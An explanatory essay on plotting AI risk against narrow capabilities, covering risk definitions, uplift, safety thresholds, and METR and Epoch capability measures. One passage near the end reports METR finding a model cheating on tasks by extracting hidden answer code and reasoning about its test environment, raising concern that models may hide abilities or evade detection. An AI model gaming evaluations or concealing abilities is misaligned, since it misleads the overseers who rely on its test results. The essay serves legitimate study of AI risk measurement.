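# Drawing curves of AI risk against progress on a narrow set of capabilities

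## What a risk curve claims

A risk curve plots the risk of a stated harm against AI systems' progress on a stated set of capabilities. The set is deliberately narrow and might include only the abilities used in AI research or in breaking into computer networks. People who draw such curves suspect that a few abilities account for most of the danger, and that overall measures of AI ability don't separate those few from the many harmless ones. AI companies already act on beliefs about these curves when they promise extra safeguards at particular levels of ability, although almost nobody would claim they could draw one with confidence.

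Lizka Vaintrob (2025) tried to draw a risk curve in *Lizka's Quick takes*, a running series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. On 1 February 2025, she wrote that she found it hard to tell how quickly the kind of AI that worried her was approaching, because people lump together very different kinds of powerful AI and because progress on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to score AI systems) differs from the progress that matters.

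Vaintrob began with a map on which ability at the relevant tasks increases to the right and breadth, the range of things a system can do, increases upward. Each definition of very powerful AI covers a region of the map, and the region for "artificial general intelligence" is wide because people use the term for so many things. A system that far surpasses people at a handful of tasks and fails at the rest sits in the bottom right corner. Vaintrob wondered in a footnote whether making such systems even better at those tasks might help, since people could use some narrow superhuman tools to deal with the risks of more general systems.

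The map led her to ask for which narrow sets of capabilities risk grows roughly in a straight line as systems improve on them. As an alternative, she asked for the narrowest set that captures "basically all the relevant info" about risk. Straightness depends on how the horizontal axis is spaced, since stretching the scale in the right places makes any steadily rising curve straight. But the claim that a set captures the relevant information is about the world and can be false. If *c* is ability on the chosen set and *z* is everything else that bears on the harm, then risk is a function R(*c*, *z*). A curve plots R against *c* while *z* stays at one stated value. Whoever draws it is claiming that two AI systems with the same *c* carry about the same risk, however much they differ otherwise.

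Vaintrob suggested that the set could be either everything necessary for AI research and development, or long-horizon planning together with technical skills. She was unsure whether something narrower, such as machine-learning engineering alone, would do. She then sketched guesses at how risk changes with progress on the AI research set. She marked the horizontal axis with milestones, which are fuzzier descriptions of real ability, rather than benchmark scores, because she thought companies focus on benchmarks in ways that make them less meaningful. She proposed using a mixture of measures to judge how near the milestones are.

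She had doubts about both axes. She did not know which milestones to use, how far apart they are, or how close half-finishing one is to finishing it. She also did not know how risk changes between milestones. Tracking AI's real-world effects would avoid some of these problems, but she thought those effects give fewer reliable early signs and depend on many things besides AI.

### What the vertical axis measures

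"Risk" can stand for several quantities, and the choice alters the curve. The definition that risk analysts still cite comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

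R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}

They added one last category, "other", for the scenarios nobody has thought of, and gave it a probability too.

If one sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities from the worst downward, the running total at each point is the chance of suffering at least that much damage. Kaplan and Garrick plotted this chance against damage and called the result a "risk curve", a confusing name here because Vaintrob's graph is different. Theirs has damage on the horizontal axis and holds the technology fixed, while hers plots risk against AI ability. The two are related because each level of ability has its own Kaplan–Garrick curve, and to plot risk against ability one has to reduce each of those curves to a single number. Kaplan and Garrick disliked doing this, and objected in particular to the formula "probability times consequence", which treats a rare disaster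 and a frequent nuisance as the same whenever the products match.

Analysts summarize the curve in different ways. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that risk can mean just the probability that a system fails within a given time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) aims for outputs such as expected annual damage, the chance that annual damage exceeds a given amount, and the chance of at least one successful incident in a year.

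A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that at ability level A criminals commit 1,000 frauds a year at $1 million each, and there is a 0.1% yearly chance of one attack costing $10 billion. At level B the number of frauds doubles, but the chance of the large attack is unchanged. At level C the chance of the large attack rises to 2%, with no further change in the number of frauds.

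| Vertical axis | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly damage | $1.01 billion | $2.01 billion | $2.20 billion |
| Yearly chance of a single loss above $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of such a loss within ten years spent at that level | 1% | 1% | 18% |

For the same world, a plot of expected damage climbs steeply and then levels off, while a plot of the chance of a very large loss stays flat and then suddenly shoots up. A ten-year figure, such as the probability of catastrophe "by 2035", depends on the speed of progress as well as on how dangerous each capability level is, because AI systems will not stay at one level for ten years.

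*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. For scale, the paper compares this with the $1 billion in California's law SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. As the paper notes, the law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas about 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from many small losses to phishing, business email fraud and off-the-shelf malware. The paper's inputs are also its own illustrative guesses, so the dollar amounts are more useful for showing how the calculation works than for showing how large the harm would be. For biological weapons the paper counts casualties, which can't be plotted on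 the same axis as dollars until someone assigns a dollar value to a life.

### Source, baseline and uplift

None of these quantities is a property of an AI model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Organization for Standardization defines a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with other things. A hazard is a risk source with an inherently harmful property, such as high voltage or a pathogen. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They expressed this symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards, which usefully shows that no finite amount of safeguarding brings the risk to zero.

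A capability is in the position of the ocean. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call model capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm comes about only through a chain of human decisions, particular targets and circumstances. Murray and colleagues break the chain into four factors for deliberate misuse:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

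When an attacker has to complete several steps, the chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step. With five steps and a 50% chance at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. An AI system that made one step certain would double that to about 6%, but might not change the number of attackers or the size of the losses. A perfect test score on that step would not measure those other factors.

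The formula measures risk against a baseline, which is the risk when nobody uses AI for the harmful purpose. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that comes from using AI. Anterola and colleagues subtract expected harm without AI from expected harm with it, then add up the differences over all the types of attack. They put the baseline for cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $67.9 billion would raise that by less than 14%, well within the uncertainty about the baseline. A curve of total harm would therefore look nearly flat, while a curve of added harm would start at zero and climb to dozens of times the legal yardstick.

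Companies do not agree on what baseline to subtract. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or their competitors' models. Baselines that move as new models are released allow what critics call a "boiling frog" problem. If each of five successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the risk has risen by 61%. A baseline fixed at "no AI" avoids this problem but is getting harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become difficult to find as attackers make AI part of their ordinary work. For loss of control, the AI system itself is the source of the risk, so there is no AI-free baseline, as Murray and colleagues note, and all the risk the curve shows is due to AI.

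### What has to stay fixed

A curve holds *z* fixed, so whoever draws it must state the value of *z*. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on how to judge the risk of advanced models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes the statement's criteria. Besides capabilities, they include the safeguards in place, foreseeable uses and misuses, the deployment setting, and the system's reach.

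Access to the model probably affects the curve's height most. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower when the developer restricts use to vetted customers or its own staff, and possibly above 1 when anyone can download the model, since downloaders can copy it, retrain it and remove its protections. To reduce their estimate of expected harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so one point on the horizontal axis can correspond to levels of risk that differ by a factor of almost seventy. Anterola and colleagues admit that the multipliers aren't based on measurements, but the same capability would still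 carry different levels of risk unless restricting access had almost no effect.

Risk managers call the risk before safeguards "inherent" and the risk that remains after them "residual". A curve can show either one, but not a mixture. Plotting residual risk requires knowing how often people get past identity checks, evade monitoring or persuade a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and developers publish little of this data.

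Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help. If better defence instead cancels 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from common frauds and malware, their total falls from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion respectively. Jackson and colleagues argue that most current risk models have a similar problem, because they assume one likely line of attack and a defender who never adapts.

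The AI system's other abilities are the hardest thing to hold fixed, because Vaintrob assumes in her question that one can ignore them. Denkenberger, a reader of her note, doubted this because he thought a system superhuman at AI coding would also need to be about as good as people at planning and deception before it became very dangerous. Murray and colleagues likewise warn that a capability of no concern on its own may be of great concern alongside another. However, Jackson and colleagues observe that capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. While that holds, one ability can stand in for many, which supports using a narrow set. It would not hold for a system that its developers had deliberately trained to excel at one thing, and a curve fitted to general-purpose models would overstate the danger of such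 a system.

Finally, a risk curve needs to specify the period it covers. Murray and colleagues look twelve months ahead, and their choice of scenarios favours kinds of attack that are already common. They think this may be justified because entirely new kinds of attack probably account for little of the risk within a year. This justification would be much weaker for a curve covering ten years.

### Thresholds as steps

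Most companies publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they will add safeguards, rather than curves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition at the time, under which a threshold is a level fixed in advance that, once a model reaches it, signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" if the safeguards stay the same. The condition about safeguards rightly holds part of *z* fixed. A threshold of this kind amounts to a curve with a single step, low on the left and high on the right, with no figure for either height. The curve shows no change in risk from progress before the step, or from progress after it until the next threshold, if the company has set one.

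A step may be a sensible rule even when the underlying risk curve is smooth, as with a speed limit. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose that extra safeguards begin when a model first completes an entire 32-step simulated attack on a company network. They argue that it is easier to agree on whether this has happened than to defend an exact success rate. They also propose higher thresholds for more advanced abilities. When a threshold is defined only in words, it is unclear exactly where it lies. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

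Older industries set their limits on the risk axis. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours, and British nuclear regulators, who call a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. These limits are horizontal lines on the graph, whereas a capability threshold is a vertical line. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to a horizontal line, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold is vertical and describes what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and converting one threshold into the other requires the curve.

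Classing a model above a risk threshold can also change the risk it poses, because the developer may respond with new safeguards. When OpenAI classed its model GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, it added safeguards and started a programme of restricted access. Each risk curve assumes a fixed level of protection, so successive models fall on different curves. Observed harm could therefore stay level while the danger at any fixed level of protection was rising.

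### What the curve needs

A numerical risk curve requires a value for each factor in the formula for harm, first without AI and then at several levels of AI ability. Jackson and colleagues sort the possible evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. The table pairs each factor with the best kind of evidence for estimating it.

| Input | Evidence that can supply it | Main weakness |
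|---|---|---|
| What the AI system can do | Benchmarks; red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system | Shows that an ability exists, not that anyone will use it |
| Attackers, attempts, success and damage without AI | Incident records, victim surveys, case studies | Uneven reporting; few details of each case |
| How much AI help improves a person's success | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI | Expensive, and tied to one model that soon goes out of date |
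| How many more people would try, and how often | Expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates and ranges from specialists | Few specialists know both AI and the field in question |
| Access and the strength of safeguards | Independent audits | Little public data |
| Strength of defences | Incident-response records, expert elicitation | Defenders adapt |
| How each of these changes as ability grows | Expert elicitation; conditional forecasts, which give a probability for an outcome if AI reaches some level | Judgement, not measurement |

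The last row determines the curve's shape. Murray and colleagues fill it in by asking specialists to imagine an AI system that can solve every task in a benchmark up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate the chance that a given step of an attack would succeed with its help. They repeat the question at about five levels of difficulty and join up the answers. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or real incidents to start from. Those results and incidents all come from existing systems, but people most want to see the part of the curve that covers more capable ones.

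## Choosing and measuring the horizontal axis

Anyone who draws a risk curve has to decide which abilities belong on the horizontal axis and how far apart to put the levels. Vaintrob's candidates for the axis were AI research, long-horizon planning with technical skill, and perhaps machine-learning engineering alone.

### The candidate sets

The case for using AI research capabilities as the horizontal axis is that a system with all of them could help build successors that are better at everything else, including whatever causes the harm. These capabilities serve a single purpose but are fairly broad, since researchers write code, run experiments, choose which questions to pursue, and judge whether surprising results are real.

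AI systems seem to be gaining engineering skill faster than judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In one test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, the models kept improving exponentially at tasks with checkable answers. A likely reason is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. It works well when a computer can check the answer, but less well when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, as when choosing a research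 direction.

Machine-learning engineering would therefore be the easiest set to measure, but it leaves out the part of research at which AI systems are weakest. That may not matter much while people can supply that part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how firm the estimate is.

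If it is roughly right, systems with poor research judgement can still double the pace, presumably because people make up for the weakness. A curve drawn against engineering alone might work reasonably well as long as people direct the research. It would be misleading for systems that do research without people, because two such systems could be equally good at engineering but differ greatly in what they achieve.

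Using long-horizon planning and technical skill as the axis requires fewer assumptions about how the harm happens. A months-long break-in to a company network requires both, as does a research project. Progress on these capabilities is less informative about the risk of mass persuasion or of a biological attack, which may depend on hands-on laboratory work. For hacking, researchers have also used narrower axes, such as scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of security tasks.

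Adding capabilities to the set makes it more plausible that two systems at the same level carry the same risk. It also makes the level harder to measure and brings the axis closer to general ability, so that the axis eventually barely isolates the few abilities thought to account for the danger.

### Scores, an index and milestones

The simplest axis is the percentage of tasks that a system solves on one benchmark, but it stops at 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests hacking. These benchmarks are saturated, meaning that AI systems solve nearly every task. A later system could be far more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra, but a curve with ExploitBench on its axis would put both at the same point.

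Epoch AI, a research organization, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale:

expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α*ᵦ*(C*ₘ* − D*ᵦ*))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests, and harder benchmarks can replace easy ones as the easy ones saturate.

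The formula doesn't determine where the scale's zero is or how large a point is. Epoch set both when it launched the index in 2025, by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some forecasters already estimate the chance of a catastrophe conditional on a given index score.

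METR's time horizon also comes from a set of test tasks, but expresses ability in hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR has used about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do many of them against the clock. Each AI system then attempts every task several times. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the chance that a system succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*:

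chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

The 50% horizon is *h*, since the bracket is zero when *t* equals *h*. The slope β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β separately for each system, choosing the values that make that system's actual successes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 18% of *h* when β is 0.8.

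Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| AI system | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
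| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% reliability and slightly behind it at 80%, although the intervals overlap in both columns. Anyone plotting risk against time horizons therefore has to choose a reliability level first. An attacker who can try repeatedly and discard the failures may care about the 50% level, while one who gets a single chance needs the 80% level.

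Time horizons measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not by how long the AI system runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now manage tasks of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. The November update added longer tasks.

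Vaintrob preferred milestones described in words to scores. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will add safeguards, includes one called "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in autumn 2026 that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

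The milestone avoids tying the axis to one test, but someone still has to measure the pace. The public part of METR's assessment relied heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and thus on benchmarks. The milestone also describes an effect of AI ability rather than the ability itself. If the curve shows the risk of runaway AI progress, the horizontal axis would include part of the outcome, and risk would rise along it partly by definition.

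### Units and the shape of the curve

Suppose the risk of some harm is 1% when AI systems have a time horizon of one hour, 2% at 10 hours, 3% at 100 hours and 4% at 1,000 hours. The last column of the table shows how such systems would score on a benchmark made up entirely of 10-hour tasks, calculated using METR's formula with β set to 1 for simplicity.

| Time horizon | Risk | Logarithm of hours | Score on 10-hour tasks |
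|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0 | 9% |
| 10 hours | 2% | 1 | 50% |
| 100 hours | 3% | 2 | 91% |
| 1,000 hours | 4% | 3 | 99% |

The graph is a straight line if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of hours. If the axis shows hours, the line flattens abruptly, since risk rises by 0.11 percentage points per hour between 1 and 10 hours and by only 0.011 between 10 and 100. If it shows the benchmark score, the line is straight until the score reaches 91% and then becomes about five times steeper, because the last tenfold increase in ability adds only eight points to the score. A reader who saw only this last graph might think that AI suddenly becomes dangerous just before it masters the benchmark.

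The general point takes one line of calculus. If *x* is the old scale and *u* = *g*(*x*) is a new one that keeps the levels in the same order, then

d*R*/d*u* = (d*R*/d*x*) / *g*′(*x*)

One can give a rising curve any positive slope at any point by choosing *g*. Only the order of the levels and the risk at each level stay the same, so the 100-hour system in the example is three times as risky as the one-hour system on every scale. But "risk grows linearly" is partly a claim about units, and it is informative only if there is some independent reason to care about them.

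Calendar time provides one such reason. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase takes about a year, so the straight line in the example means that risk rises by one percentage point a year. Knowing this rate would help someone planning defences, but it would change as soon as the pace of progress did.

Another reasonable choice is a scale on which equal steps are equally hard for AI systems to make. Time horizons do not quite provide this, even on a logarithmic scale. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In the fitted relationship, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and followed close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier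 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If risk rose by the same amount in each step, a curve of risk against difficulty would be much steeper over the first step.

Points on the Epoch index are equal only in the sense defined by its formula. The zero is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150. Anthropic's milestone has a related problem, because saying that progress has doubled in speed requires comparing recent gains with gains lower on the scale, and a different S-shaped function could make the recent gains look larger or smaller.

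### Distances between milestones

Even with agreed units, it is hard to measure how far apart two systems are. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how estimates changed when METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected some of the old ones. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The gap between the two models therefore grew from a factor of 16 to a factor of 59, or from four doublings to almost six. On a logarithmic axis, a risk curve through these two models would have become about a third less steep, even though the models and their risks had not changed.

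The scale is most uncertain for long tasks. In the enlarged collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In its March post, METR reports that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

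With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error equals a little over four months of progress, which is tolerable in a forecast of when something will happen. It is a bigger problem if experts have estimated the risk from "AI systems that can do 40-hour tasks", because a system that METR measures at 40 hours might really have a horizon of 17 or 92 hours.

Partial completion is hard to translate into a level of danger. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and reports that, on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about 50% thus came largely from a split between tasks it could do and tasks it could not. An attacker who needs one particular task that the model can't do gets no help from its success on the others. Half-finishing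 a milestone may bring almost none of the danger of finishing it, or most of it if people can easily do the missing half.

Long projects make the distances even more uneven. As Metavert points out, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a chain of twenty steps only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the chain 82% of the time. A four-point improvement on a test of single steps can therefore more than double the number of finished projects.

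### How scores part from ability

In a follow-up to her note, Vaintrob listed ways benchmarks mislead, beginning with tests that cover only a simplified part of the ability they are named after. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work that Epoch needed done. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index.

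Training can widen the gap because developers train models heavily on checkable problems, which also make up most of the benchmarks. Scores may therefore improve faster than the rest of the ability, even if no developer is aiming at a particular benchmark. Contamination, in which test questions or answers get into the training data, is a more direct danger. To look for it, METR recalculated horizons using only the roughly 85% of tasks that it had kept private. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

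The reason was a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had never managed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects an innocent explanation, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at problems of this type. Whether or not there was contamination, a few tasks moved the leading model's position by 40%.

Some benchmarks exaggerate progress because their designers keep only questions that current models get wrong. Those models then start near zero, however good they are at the subject. Some of their failures will also have been bad luck, so even an unimproved model would do a little better on a second attempt. Vaintrob gave Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, as an example of a test that can exaggerate newer models' progress.

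A test also needs questions that the model fails, since otherwise it gives only a lower limit on ability. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and that METR's initial interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

A model's score also depends on the software around it and how much computing it may use, so Jackson and colleagues say that risk assessments should usually cover whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than models alone. When METR ran the same tasks in two testing environments, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was 122 minutes in the first and 164 in the second, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes in the first and 6.0 in the second. Random variation between runs accounts for part of these differences, but METR found a statistically significant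 difference in GPT-4o's task scores.

Computing budgets may matter more. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post critical of METR, cites a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute in which scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity changed with the number of attempts and the amount of text a model could generate. A well-funded attacker may therefore get better results from a model than its published score suggests. Scores can also leave out speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. A graph of scores would show the gain of about seven points but not the time saved, which might let an attacker make almost twice as many attempts in the same period.

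By mid-2026, cheating by models had made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three measurements robust. It makes sense to count cheating as failure when measuring what a model can do within the rules. But a model that finds unguarded answers shows some skill at exploiting weaknesses in software, and that skill is part of what the axis should measure for a curve about hacking.

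METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. A model that recognizes a test could behave better there than elsewhere, or hide an ability it would use elsewhere. METR worries that if later models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. Contamination and training to the test push scores above real ability, while small budgets and concealment push them below it, so no single correction can turn a score into a measure of ability.

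### Research tasks inside OpenAI

One way to get closer to real ability is to record how AI systems do on the actual work people give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It also reports OpenAI researchers' use of agents, the number of experiments they run and an OpenAI version of the Epoch index. Together, these measures are close to the mixture Vaintrob had in mind.

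Success rates vary widely by task, so the average depends on which tasks researchers hand over. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If researchers handed over equal numbers of each, the average would be 52%. With three checks for every coding task, it would be about 66%, with no change in ability. Researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, in which case the success rate would understate any improvement.

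These numbers matter for a risk curve mainly because of how far they are from the benchmarks. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of around three hours. The work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is about thirteen times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability by converting Epoch index scores into METR horizons. Its benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

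Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. The figures show that "can do 40-hour tasks" means very different things on a clean test and in a working laboratory, but risk is not necessarily lower by the same factor, because some harmful work resembles the clean test. For example, an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and can let an agent try again. The laboratory figures are probably the better guide for a curve about automated AI research, and the benchmarks may be the better guide for some kinds of hacking.

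### Whether a narrow axis can be isolated

There is a good deal of evidence that abilities rise together, which would let one ability serve as a proxy for many. The Epoch index can work only to the extent that one number per model predicts that model's scores on many benchmarks. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, though at different levels. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra separate index scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, both within four points of its overall score of 166.

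Comparisons across several years make abilities look more closely connected than they are. Newer models generally have more computing power and better training behind them, which raises their scores on nearly everything, so even two quite separate skills would rise together. Similarly, children with larger shoes tend to have larger vocabularies because they are older. A fairer test is to compare models of about the same date and general level, whose rankings can differ from one ability to another. GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering, 164 against 167. Replacing the general index with the software one therefore reverses the order of two leading models, which stretching a single scale could not do. The gaps are small, though, and a different selection of software benchmarks might close them.

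Evidence from 2026 suggests a larger separation between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. A computer can check much of engineering, mathematics and hacking, so an axis made from any one of them will probably track the others for as long as developers train general-purpose models on all three. An axis for research judgement would be more distinct, but few tests exist to build it from.

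Correlation also doesn't show what would happen if a developer changed one ability and left the rest alone, for instance by training a model to lose its hacking skills. A curve based on the narrow set predicts that the risk from hacking would fall to the level for a much weaker model, while a curve based on general ability predicts almost no change. Testing these predictions requires systems that match on the general index but differ sharply on the narrow set, and few ordinary general-purpose models do.

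## What theory says about the shape

Existing AI systems provide only a few points on a risk curve, and many different curves fit those points. Simple models help us choose among these curves because each model shows what shape would follow from a particular assumption about how harm occurs. They are much less useful for estimating how high the curve is.

### Chains of steps

If the steps of a project succeed or fail independently, a project of *n* steps, each with probability *p* of success, succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. The table extends the earlier example of five steps with a 50% chance of success at each.

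| Chance at each step | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 55% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% |
| 80% | 33% | 98% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

When an attack requires five steps to succeed, steady progress on each step makes the risk from a single attempt accelerate. Raising the success rate at each step from 50% to 60% adds less than five percentage points to the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26. If the attacker can try ten times, the risk curve has nearly levelled off by the time a single attempt has a one-in-three chance of success. However, repetition helps this much only if luck decides each attempt, and it does not help with the tasks that METR found AI systems fail every time.

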